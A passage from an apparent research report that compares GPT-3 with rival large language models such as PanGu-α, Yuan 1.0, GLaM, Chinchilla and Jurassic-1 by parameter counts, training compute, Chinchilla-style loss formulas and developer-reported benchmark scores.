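Either token count fits the dates. The training text includes web pages up to December 2020 and the report came out in April 2021, which leaves less than four months for training. According to VentureBeat, each of the 2,048 Huawei chips had a peak speed of 256 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, training would have taken about 50 days on the 409 billion tokens and about 5 days on the 40 billion. The team moved half the chips to other experiments midway through the run, which seems more plausible if the run lasted seven weeks than if it lasted five days.

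The evidence somewhat favors 40 billion tokens, though that figure would mean the developers' own table contains an error. If it is right, PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but far less training. If the higher count is right, PanGu-α had more training text than GPT-3, and the claim of equivalence fails only because comparable tests are lacking.

### Total and active parameters

A sparse model has two parameter counts, and the larger one usually appears in the headline. Take a model with 20 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 blocks, called experts, of 5 billion parameters each. For each token, a routing component chooses two of the experts. The counts are

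total = 20 + 64 × 5 = 340 billion

active = 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 billion.

The model has almost twice as many parameters as GPT-3 in total, but its active parameters number about one-sixth of GPT-3's. The developer needs enough memory to hold all 340 billion parameters, but the computation for each token depends mostly on the 30 billion active ones. Doubling the number of experts to 128 would raise the total to 660 billion and hardly change the computation per token.

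The active count is also an imperfect guide to ability. Different tokens go to different experts, so the whole model can store more than a dense model with 30 billion parameters. How much more depends on how well the routing works and how much text each expert processes in training.

Google's Switch Transformer, from January 2021, sends each token to a single expert in each sparse layer. The largest version, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has about nine times as many as GPT-3. Google's researchers tested the models mainly by fine-tuning them and did not publish few-shot scores on GPT-3's tests. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the 1.6-trillion-parameter version scored about two points lower than one with 395 billion parameters. The researchers suggested that this was because the smaller version did about ten times as much computation per token.

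Even less is known about Wu Dao 2.0. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented it in June 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters and claimed record benchmark results, but did not publish a technical report on the full model. Outsiders could not tell whether the full model or smaller models from the same project had produced the results. Its parameter count was therefore no reason to rank it above GPT-3 in few-shot ability.

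GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, has stronger evidence behind it. It has 1.2 trillion parameters, but only 96.6 billion (8%) are active for each token, according to *Compute-intensive models*. That is a little over half of GPT-3's count. Google trained GLaM on 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, taken from a filtered collection of 1.6 trillion. Google reported that GLaM averaged 62.7 on 29 tasks with no examples in the prompt, compared with 56.9 for GPT-3. With several examples, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2.

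GLaM scored higher than GPT-3 but would rank below it by active parameters. By total parameters, GLaM would rank above GPT-3, in line with their scores, but below Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0, for which nobody had published comparable scores. GLaM's higher scores can't be credited to its sparse design alone, because the model was also trained on twice as much text, which was filtered differently.

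Developers can also build a larger sparse model from an existing model instead of starting again. In *PanGu-Σ* (2023), Huawei's researchers extended PanGu-α into a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters. The new model inherited parameters from PanGu-α and had more than five times as many in total.

### GPT-3's size as a target

Villalobos and colleagues collected the parameter counts of 238 notable machine-learning models and found a gap in the sizes of the language models that followed GPT-3. From 2020 onwards, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a cluster had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between.

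To check whether chance could explain this gap, they ran 10,000 simulations in which model size grew exponentially with random scatter. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000 for the whole dataset and about 1 in 50 for language models alone. The language-model test is fairer because those models account for most of the gap, so the evidence against chance is weaker than the first figure suggests. That test used 71 language models, only 12 of them above the gap.

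A few models did fall in this range. Villalobos and colleagues included only the largest model from each paper, which left out a 39-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. They also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic that did not meet their standard for notability. They were still surprised that so few developers had chosen a size in this range for their main model.

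Villalobos and colleagues' best-supported explanation is that developers were trying to beat GPT-3. Its tenfold jump in size had shown that making models larger still improved them. To beat it at generating text, a developer had to build something bigger or find a better method. A 40-billion-parameter model built with the usual method would have been expensive without setting a record. The models above the gap fit this explanation, since most claimed the best results in English, Chinese or Korean text generation. Those below it more often served other purposes, such as speech recognition, Arabic or Japanese text, or new training methods. This contrast is only rough, because Villalobos and colleagues sorted the models from quick readings of the papers' abstracts.

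A rival explanation is hardware. Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters, so by standard methods a single graphics chip can train a model of only one or two billion parameters. The 8 or 16 chips in one machine can train one of about 20 billion. Beyond that, engineers have to split the model between machines with slower connections, which takes substantial new software. Once they have done that work, it makes sense to go well past 20 billion. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that this threshold exists, but the practitioners they consulted did not name it as a major reason for their choices of model size.

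One weakness of the target explanation is that no gap followed Word2Vec, an earlier language system that was also about ten times larger than its predecessors. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was different because its size greatly increased training cost and because researchers had by then begun to rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size and data. They are not confident that the target explains the whole gap.

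If developers chose model sizes even partly to pass GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, then the parameter counts of 2021, such as Jurassic-1 Jumbo's 178 billion, largely reflect what they wanted to announce. A team with that goal will pass 175 billion whether or not it has enough text, computing time or skill to make good use of the extra parameters. It also has less reason to try giving a smaller model more training, as DeepMind later did with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which outperformed much larger models.

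### What a large model proved

Parameter count is better evidence of engineering ability than of language ability. Storing PanGu-α takes about 750 gigabytes of memory, and training it takes several times more, but the processors then available had 30 to 40 gigabytes each. Zeng and colleagues therefore divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four, cut the main parameter tables in each layer into 8 slices, and split each batch of text into 16 parts. This gave 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 pieces of work, one for each processor.

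The chips constantly exchanged results, and some connections between them were faster than others. The team put the 8 slices of each layer on chips within one server, where the connections were fastest, and spread the groups of layers over the servers in a rack. Each rack held a complete copy of the model and worked on its own share of the text. A mistake in this arrangement would have left chips idle or exhausted their memory. The team used Huawei's chips and software, so the run was also evidence that a developer could train at GPT-3's scale without the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used.

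This evidence depends on a real training run, since a developer could run an enormous network for a few steps as a demonstration. PanGu-α's falling loss rules that out, even though the run processed only 40 billion tokens. The project continued, and Zeng, Su and colleagues (2022) reported in *Pengcheng-PanGu* that their method could spread training efficiently over 4,096 processors. The team had also released its model-splitting software in MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework, so other developers could use it instead of solving the same problems again.

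Researchers disagreed about the value of such a feat. Maria Antoniak, a language-processing researcher at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that training so large a model was "always an engineering feat", but she found the Chinese dataset more interesting than the architecture. VentureBeat also quoted an earlier interview with Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who compared very large language models to a skyscraper in an oil-rich country. He argued that building one takes a lot of money and engineering but brings no scientific advance in itself. His objection matters less for a study of diffusion, because a developer that repeats a known result has still acquired the ability to produce it.

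Size also predicts ability fairly well within one family of models, as it did for GPT-3's trivia scores and PanGu-α's perplexity. But the PanGu-α models differed in more than size. According to the published settings, the 13-billion-parameter model processed more than twice as many tokens as the 2.6-billion one. Between families, size can be a very poor predictor. Meta AI's LLaMA-13B, with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, later beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) attributes this to more training tokens and better-filtered text.

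## Training compute, data and loss

Training compute depends on both a model's parameter count and how much text it was trained on. Unlike parameter count alone, it distinguishes between two models of equal size when one was trained on ten times as much text. Outsiders can calculate it from the parameter count and the number of training tokens, which many developers publish.

### Six operations per parameter per token

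Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. For each parameter, the computer has to find how the error would change if the parameter changed. It also has to find how the error would change if the parameter's input changed, because an earlier layer produced that input and needs adjusting too. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter. A model with N parameters that processes D tokens therefore needs about

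C ≈ 6 · N · D

floating-point operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule a few months before GPT-3's paper came out. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, derives it in the same way.

For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This is exactly the total in the paper because Brown and colleagues used the same formula, so the published figure is an estimate rather than a measurement from the chips. They also give the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

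The rule leaves out the attention operations that compare tokens with one another, which use no parameters. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these add 6 · L · S · d operations per token, where L is the number of layers, S the number of input tokens and d the width of the network. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is about 1.4% of the total. Brown and colleagues ignored these operations and put them at usually less than 10% of the total for the models they analysed.

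For a sparse model, N must be the number of active parameters. Google's GLaM had 96.6 billion active parameters and processed 600 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 11% more than GPT-3. Using its total of 1.2 trillion parameters would make the estimate twelve times too high.

The rule also counts only the text that contributed to the finished model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months, hardware failures forced Meta AI's engineers to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Several times the loss shot up, and they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with smaller adjustments. 6 · N · D leaves out the work abandoned this way, as well as the smaller experiments that precede a large run.

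### The dense rivals by compute

The table applies the rule to GPT-3 and its dense rivals. Token counts for Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The reported values are published totals, some of which were counted differently. The last column compares the calculated values. HyperCLOVA is missing because Naver's paper did not cover the full-size model.

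| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens processed (billions) | Calculated compute (10^23 FLOP) | Reported compute (10^23 FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 174.6 | 300 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.00 |
| PanGu-α, if 40 billion tokens | 207.0 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| PanGu-α, if 409 billion tokens | 207.0 | 409 | 5.08 | – | 1.62 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 | 300 | 3.20 | – | 1.02 |
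| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 | 180 | 2.65 | 3.54 | 0.84 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 8.59 | – | 2.73 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 1.60 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | about 300 | 3.15 | 4.30 | 1.00 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 366 | 3.86 | – | 1.23 |

Most of these developers trained on close to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and changed the number of parameters, so the ranking by compute mostly follows the ranking by size. The clearest exception is Yuan 1.0, which is larger than GPT-3 but used 16% less compute. PanGu-α could be another, depending on which of its two token counts is right.

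Hoffmann and colleagues, using a more detailed count, give a training compute total for Gopher that is 14% above the calculated one. Differences of that size between published values can result from counting methods alone, and Jurassic-1's lead over GPT-3 is only 2%.

OPT-175B almost certainly processed about 300 billion tokens in training, which means it matched GPT-3 in compute as well as in size. Some sources give 180 billion, which would put its compute at 60% of GPT-3's, but Zhang and colleagues give that figure as the size of the text collection. The model would therefore have gone through the collection an average of 1.7 times. They also write that the learning rate, the size of the adjustments in each training step, declined over 300 billion tokens, which suggests a run of about that length. *OPT 175B*, a web page about the training run, puts the total compute at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP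 and cites Meta AI's final project update. If the engineers saved memory by recalculating intermediate results, each parameter took 8 operations per token instead of 6, and the total implies 307 billion tokens. With 6 operations it would imply 410 billion, well past the end of the planned schedule. A run of 180 billion tokens would have needed at most 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 8 operations.

### Yuan 1.0

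Yuan 1.0, a model from the Chinese server maker Inspur, appeared to have used more training compute than GPT-3 because of the same choice between 6 and 8 operations. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presented it as the largest dense model then in existence. Inspur trained it on 2,128 graphics chips. A table in the paper lists 4,095 petaflop/s-days for Yuan 1.0, 3,640 for GPT-3 and 796 for PanGu-α. On these figures, Yuan 1.0 used 12% more compute than GPT-3.

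Wu and colleagues calculated the training compute for the two Chinese models as 8 × tokens × parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory. Inspur's engineers discarded many of them and recalculated them during the backward pass, which amounts to a second forward pass. The factor of 8 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: 2 for the first forward pass, 2 for the second and 4 for the backward pass.

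The paper states this factor and the reason for it, but the GPT-3 figure in the same table was calculated with a factor of 6. Using 6 for both models gives 3,072 petaflop/s-days for Yuan 1.0 and 3,640 for GPT-3, while using 8 gives 4,095 and 4,850. Either way, Yuan 1.0 used 84% as much compute as GPT-3.

A factor of 6 is better than 8 for comparing how much training models received. The factor of 8 includes a second forward pass, which produces the same numbers as the first and adds nothing to the training. Whether that pass is needed depends on how much memory the chips have, so two developers could train identical models on identical text and report totals a third apart. The factor of 8 is correct for working out how long the chips were busy or how much electricity they used.

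The large model had more parameters than GPT-3 but took less compute, only because it was trained on less text, 180 billion tokens. Inspur had plenty of text available. Wu and colleagues had filtered 5 terabytes of high-quality Chinese text from about 850 terabytes of raw data, enough to train the model without using any of it twice. They trained two test models of 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Training the large model on that many tokens would have taken about 5,100 petaflop/s-days by the 6-operation rule, two-thirds more than it received.

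### Losses in different languages

The same table in Wu and colleagues' paper gives training losses of 1.64 for Yuan 1.0, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α, and they point out that Yuan's is the smallest. These losses don't directly show which model had learned most, because the three models predicted different text and divided it into tokens differently.

The length of the tokens alone can change the loss. Suppose a model's penalties over a page of text add up to 1,000. If its tokenizer splits the page into 500 tokens, the loss is 2.00. If another model's tokenizer, with a larger vocabulary, splits the same page into 400 tokens and the penalties again add up to 1,000, the loss is 2.50, even though both models predicted the page equally well. The 0.50 difference in this invented example is several times the 0.09 difference between Yuan 1.0 and GPT-3.

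Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on several kinds of English text and found that moving to a different kind changed the loss by a roughly constant amount. The same model can therefore have different losses on books, encyclopedia articles and web pages. There is no reason to expect equally good English and Chinese models to have the same loss. Filtering the text also changes the loss, because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. So does repetition in training, because a model predicts a passage better if it has already seen it. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning.

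PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 are both Chinese models, but their developers filtered different text collections and built separate tokenizers, so the gap between their training losses, 2.49 and 1.64, does not measure a difference in quality. Yuan 1.0 may well have been the better model, but showing that would require results from shared tests.

Researchers can correct for the tokenizer only when every model predicted the same text. They add up each model's penalties over the text and divide by a common unit, such as the number of characters. Zhang and colleagues did something similar to compare OPT-175B with several dialogue models. They converted all the perplexities to the tokenizer of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

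### How to divide a compute budget

A given amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most additional compute should go into model size. They estimated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice helps explain why so many rivals made models larger than GPT-3 but kept the number of training tokens near 300 billion.

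Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they trained models of different sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity to make use of all their text and the largest reached the compute limit before they had been trained on enough. The best model size grew with the budget, and the best number of tokens grew at almost the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the amount of text about 3.2 times larger.

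The two teams' results differed partly because of the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually during training, and the loss improves as the rate approaches its final value. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, regardless of how long each was trained. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a loss measured partway through such a schedule is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. In their own runs, they matched the schedule to the number of training tokens. Most of their models also had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million.

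They then tested the prediction at about 190 times their largest experimental budget. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had been trained on 300 billion tokens using 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. It also beat GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-Turing NLG had 7.6 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used almost 50% more compute.

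The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is much stronger evidence than the comparisons between developers, because one laboratory trained both models with a similar budget to test a prediction. It shows that size is a poor guide to ability when the amount of training varies. Compute is also an incomplete guide, since the two models used almost the same amount. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later researchers reproduced the scaling result, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust to sizeable disturbances.

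### The loss formula

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to the results of all their experiments:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The term with N is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the added loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the N term. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

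These values do not fit the experiments well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a graph in the paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. One sign of trouble was the stated precision, which would have required about 600,000 training runs when the team had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected fit is

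L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The correction also removes a contradiction in the original paper. Its fitted formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

The next table uses it to estimate a loss for each model as if all the developers had used DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

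| Model | Penalty for limited parameters | Penalty for limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 0.053 | 0.159 | 2.029 |
| PanGu-α, if 40 billion tokens | 0.056 | 0.276 | 2.149 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but they lower its predicted loss by only 0.014. The penalty for limited training text was far larger than the penalty for limited parameters, and the developers did nothing to reduce it. Chinchilla has fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its extra training text lowers the predicted loss by more than its smaller size raises it. The formula predicts a slightly higher loss for Yuan 1.0 than for GPT-3, the reverse of their order in Inspur's table. However, differences of one or two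 hundredths are too small to rank real models, because the predictions are extrapolations and don't account for text quality.

PanGu-α shows what an extreme shortage of text could do. If its largest version really trained on 40 billion tokens, its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.056 + 0.276 = 2.149.

A model trained on 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3, has a text penalty of 0.132. To end up with the same loss of 2.149, it could afford a parameter penalty of 0.200, and the formula gives that penalty to a model with

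N = (482.01 / 0.200)^(1 / 0.3478) ≈ 5.3 billion parameters.

By this estimate, a model with 207 billion parameters and so little training would predict text about as well as one a fortieth of its size with a normal amount of training, which would need about a fifth of the compute. The smaller model's size falls between two models in OpenAI's own series, which have 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens. The original formula gives an even smaller equivalent, with 3.7 billion parameters using its unrounded values or 2.8 billion using the rounded ones.

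The result is only an illustration, partly because of the spread from 2.8 to 5.3 billion. The recovered data also stop at 16.2 billion parameters, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), so PanGu-α is 13 times larger than any model behind the corrected formula. Those models used DeepMind's text, split with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, while PanGu-α learned mostly from Chinese text with a vocabulary of 40,000. The 2.149 is therefore not comparable with the 2.49 that Zeng and colleagues measured.

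PanGu-α's actual loss could be higher than the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues left five experiments out of their fit because the losses were far higher than expected. Those experiments had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and PanGu-α would have 0.19 with 40 billion tokens. The comparison with GPT-3 also depends on that token count. With 409 billion tokens, PanGu-α's predicted loss would be 1.991, slightly better than GPT-3's.

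### A threshold for GPT-3-like models

Cottier made training compute the main test for including a model in his study of how GPT-3's capabilities spread. His definition of a GPT-3-like model requires a dense, left-to-right design, at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and enough training text to approximately follow the scaling laws of either Kaplan and colleagues or Hoffmann and colleagues. GPT-3 itself would not meet the definition under Hoffmann and colleagues' laws alone, because it was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for their model, Chinchilla.

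Cottier uses the threshold as a stand-in for how powerful a model is. He bases this on Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls steadily as compute grows, and on outside researchers' methods for estimating compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, loss is proportional to C^−0.05 when a developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. A model at Cottier's threshold, with about a third of GPT-3's compute, would therefore have a loss only about 6% higher.

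Cottier also calls compute a flawed proxy, because a developer can waste any amount of it and it does not translate directly into performance. He considers it good enough for large language models trained on broad collections of text, but still compares the models' overall capability separately.

The threshold works reasonably well for the models of 2021 and 2022. Every row in the compute table passes except PanGu-α with 40 billion tokens, which reaches half the required amount. With this lower token count, the threshold excludes a model that is larger than GPT-3. Cottier included PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the research collective EleutherAI, in his database as apparently failed efforts to produce a GPT-3-like model.

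The compute threshold doesn't rank the models that pass it by ability. Megatron-Turing NLG used more training compute than Chinchilla, but Chinchilla performed better. The 16% difference in compute between Yuan 1.0 and GPT-3 also isn't enough to conclude that Yuan 1.0 was 16% less capable, because differences in training text and method could easily have a larger effect.

### LLaMA-13B

The definition can also exclude a model that beat GPT-3 on MMLU and some other tests, as it does with LLaMA-13B, a small model from 2023. Meta AI trained it on a trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. This is below Cottier's threshold, so a list of GPT-3-like models with a strict cutoff of 10^23 FLOP would leave it out.

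Part of the reduction in compute comes from dividing it differently between parameters and tokens. Under the corrected loss formula, the combination that matches GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute is about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 60% of what OpenAI used. This reduction comes from applying the Chinchilla result alone, without better text or a better network.

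LLaMA-13B went well below that amount. It has 77 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that make best use of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this practice as deliberate overtraining. The developer accepts a less efficient training run to get a small model that is cheap to use. The corrected formula gives LLaMA-13B a predicted loss of 2.049, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.009, so the formula cannot explain LLaMA-13B's better test scores. Cleaner text is a likely reason, and a better network design may be another.

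The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability therefore falls over time, as developers learn to use it better. It fell by a factor of four in the 33 months between GPT-3's paper and the release of LLaMA in February 2023, halving about every 16 months. At that pace, the compute needed to match GPT-3 would have dropped below 10^23 FLOP around August 2022.

This is a rough estimate from a single pair of models. The halving time may well have been shorter, because Meta AI was not trying to minimize training compute, and a developer with that aim might have matched GPT-3 with less compute or done so earlier. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests, because a team that filters its training text with particular tests in mind can improve more on those tests than in general. Still, a fixed compute threshold that suited the models of 2021 becomes steadily less suitable for later ones,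 and a rival that needs less compute than GPT-3 did is not necessarily behind it.

### Loss as a measure of ability

Loss, unlike compute, reflects what a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues tested how well loss predicts ability. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same collection, using the same tokenizer. Models with equal losses got similar scores on a range of tests, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more training. On some harder tests, scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, after which they began to rise.

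Loss therefore predicts test performance better than size does, because it reflects both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher because it was trained on more tokens, a difference that size alone doesn't capture. But Du and colleagues could compare losses directly only because they used the same text and tokenizer for all their models, and rival developers use different ones.

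To compare GPT-3 with a rival by loss, a researcher would have to run both models on the same passages, preferably ones that neither had seen in training, and divide each model's total loss by the number of characters. The researcher would need the probability each model gives to every token, which requires either the weights or a service that returns those probabilities. Outsiders had neither for the largest PanGu-α. Even with access, English passages would favour GPT-3 and Chinese ones would favour PanGu-α or Yuan 1.0, so a fair comparison would need separate results for each language.

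## Benchmark scores in the developers' own reports

Outsiders could not compare the losses of GPT-3 and its rivals, so most of what they knew about the rivals' abilities came from tests that the developers had chosen, run and reported themselves. Benchmark parity, meaning equal scores within a stated margin on the same tests under the same conditions, can be written as a formula. For n tests, let rᵢ be the rival's percentage on test i and gᵢ GPT-3's. The average difference is

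D = (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − gᵢ).

The rival is at parity if D is between −m and +m, where m is the margin, and ahead if D is greater than m. A stricter version applies the margin to each test separately, so a strong result on one test can't make up for a weak one on another.

### Four choices behind a claim of parity

Applying the formula requires choosing the tests, the number of examples in the prompt, the source of GPT-3's scores and the margin.

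The choice of tests alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 80 on a trivia test and 50 on a reading test, while model B scores 70 and 56. Model A leads on average, by 65 to 63. If a developer adds a second reading test and the models again score 50 and 56, model B leads by 60.7 to 60, because reading now counts for two-thirds of the average. Brown and colleagues plotted an average over 42 tests to show how GPT-3 improved with size, but warned that this average was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

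The number of examples in the prompt matters most where the model has trouble identifying the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 60.5% with no examples, 76.7% with one and 77.5% with several. On WiC, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, all eight sizes of GPT-3 scored exactly zero without examples, although guessing would give about 50%. That score probably results from the way the prompt was set up and doesn't measure the models' knowledge of word meanings.

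A developer can copy GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, take them from a third party or run GPT-3 again through OpenAI's API. The results can differ widely. AI21 Labs ran GPT-3 on BoolQ with no examples in the prompt and got 75.9%, more than 15 points above the published 60.5%. AI21's own model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, scored 73.5%, which is 13 points above GPT-3's published score but 2.4 points below the score AI21 measured.

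The margin should at least cover the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). AI21 used 277 questions for RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 2.9 points. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, has 10,042 questions, so a score of 79% has a standard error of 0.4 points. A margin of two points, close to the 2% that Cottier requires of a replication, is therefore generous for HellaSwag and too narrow for RTE. It is reasonable for an average over several tests.

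### Jurassic-1

The developers of three dense English-language rivals to GPT-3 published comparisons with it in 2021, but only AI21 Labs ran GPT-3 for its comparison. *Jurassic-1*, the company's white paper by Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, describes Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model close to GPT-3 in size and amount of training but with fewer, wider layers (76 to GPT-3's 96). The design follows a theory that a network of this size works best with around 80 layers. The model's large vocabulary includes phrases of several words, such as people's names, so it splits English text into 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 does.

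Lieber and colleagues at AI21 tested GPT-3 through two paid services in OpenAI's API, Davinci and Curie. Because OpenAI's documentation did not give their sizes, the researchers compared their scores with those in OpenAI's paper and inferred that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter model and Curie the 6.7-billion-parameter one. They acknowledged that the API might run slightly different models from those in the paper.

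AI21 first measured how well each model predicted text from 19 collections, using the penalty per byte because the models' tokenizers differ. Jurassic-1 Jumbo averaged 0.488 and GPT-3 averaged 0.564, and Jurassic-1 did better on 16 of the 19 collections. Its lead was large on computer code (0.248 against 0.447) and on a collection of company emails (0.431 against 0.664), but small on general web pages (0.464 against 0.484). GPT-3 was ahead on one of the book collections. The white paper describes the training text only as publicly available and partly modelled on GPT-3's. If AI21 included more code and email than OpenAI had, much of the lead would come from the mix of text rather than the network.

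The main comparison used ten zero-shot tests, meaning the prompt contained no examples. Lieber and colleagues preferred this setting because few-shot results depend on which examples the tester picks. The table adds the zero-shot scores from OpenAI's paper. ARC has school science questions, PIQA has questions about everyday physical tasks, and RACE has reading questions from English exams. In StoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a short story, and in Winogrande it picks the noun a pronoun refers to.

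| Test | GPT-3, OpenAI's paper | GPT-3, run by AI21 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 50.2 | 48.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| RACE, middle school | 58.4 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| StoryCloze | 83.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
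| Winogrande | 70.2 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| Average | 66.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

In AI21's run, the two models have equal averages. GPT-3 leads on five tests, Jurassic-1 leads on three, and they tie on two. The equal averages depend heavily on RTE, the smallest test. Without it, GPT-3 would lead by 0.7 points, and with OpenAI's published RTE score, GPT-3 would be slightly ahead on that test too. Using OpenAI's published scores throughout puts Jurassic-1 half a point ahead, but only because of GPT-3's low BoolQ result. All these differences are well within a two-point margin, so the models remain at parity after each change, although which one leads varies.

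There is much less few-shot evidence. Jurassic-1's tokenizer fits 39% more text into a 2,048-token prompt, which leaves room for more examples. Lieber and colleagues found that accuracy on two text-classification tasks kept rising beyond the number of examples GPT-3 could fit. But they ran this experiment on their 7.5-billion-parameter model and on Curie, and published no few-shot comparison between Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the full-sized GPT-3.

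Yoav Shoham, AI21's co-chief executive, said the company was "proud to have equaled" GPT-3 (Globes, *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*). Jurassic-1's zero-shot results support that claim. He also said that Jurassic-1 was better in certain areas, and the best evidence for that is how well it predicts specialised text.

### Megatron-Turing NLG

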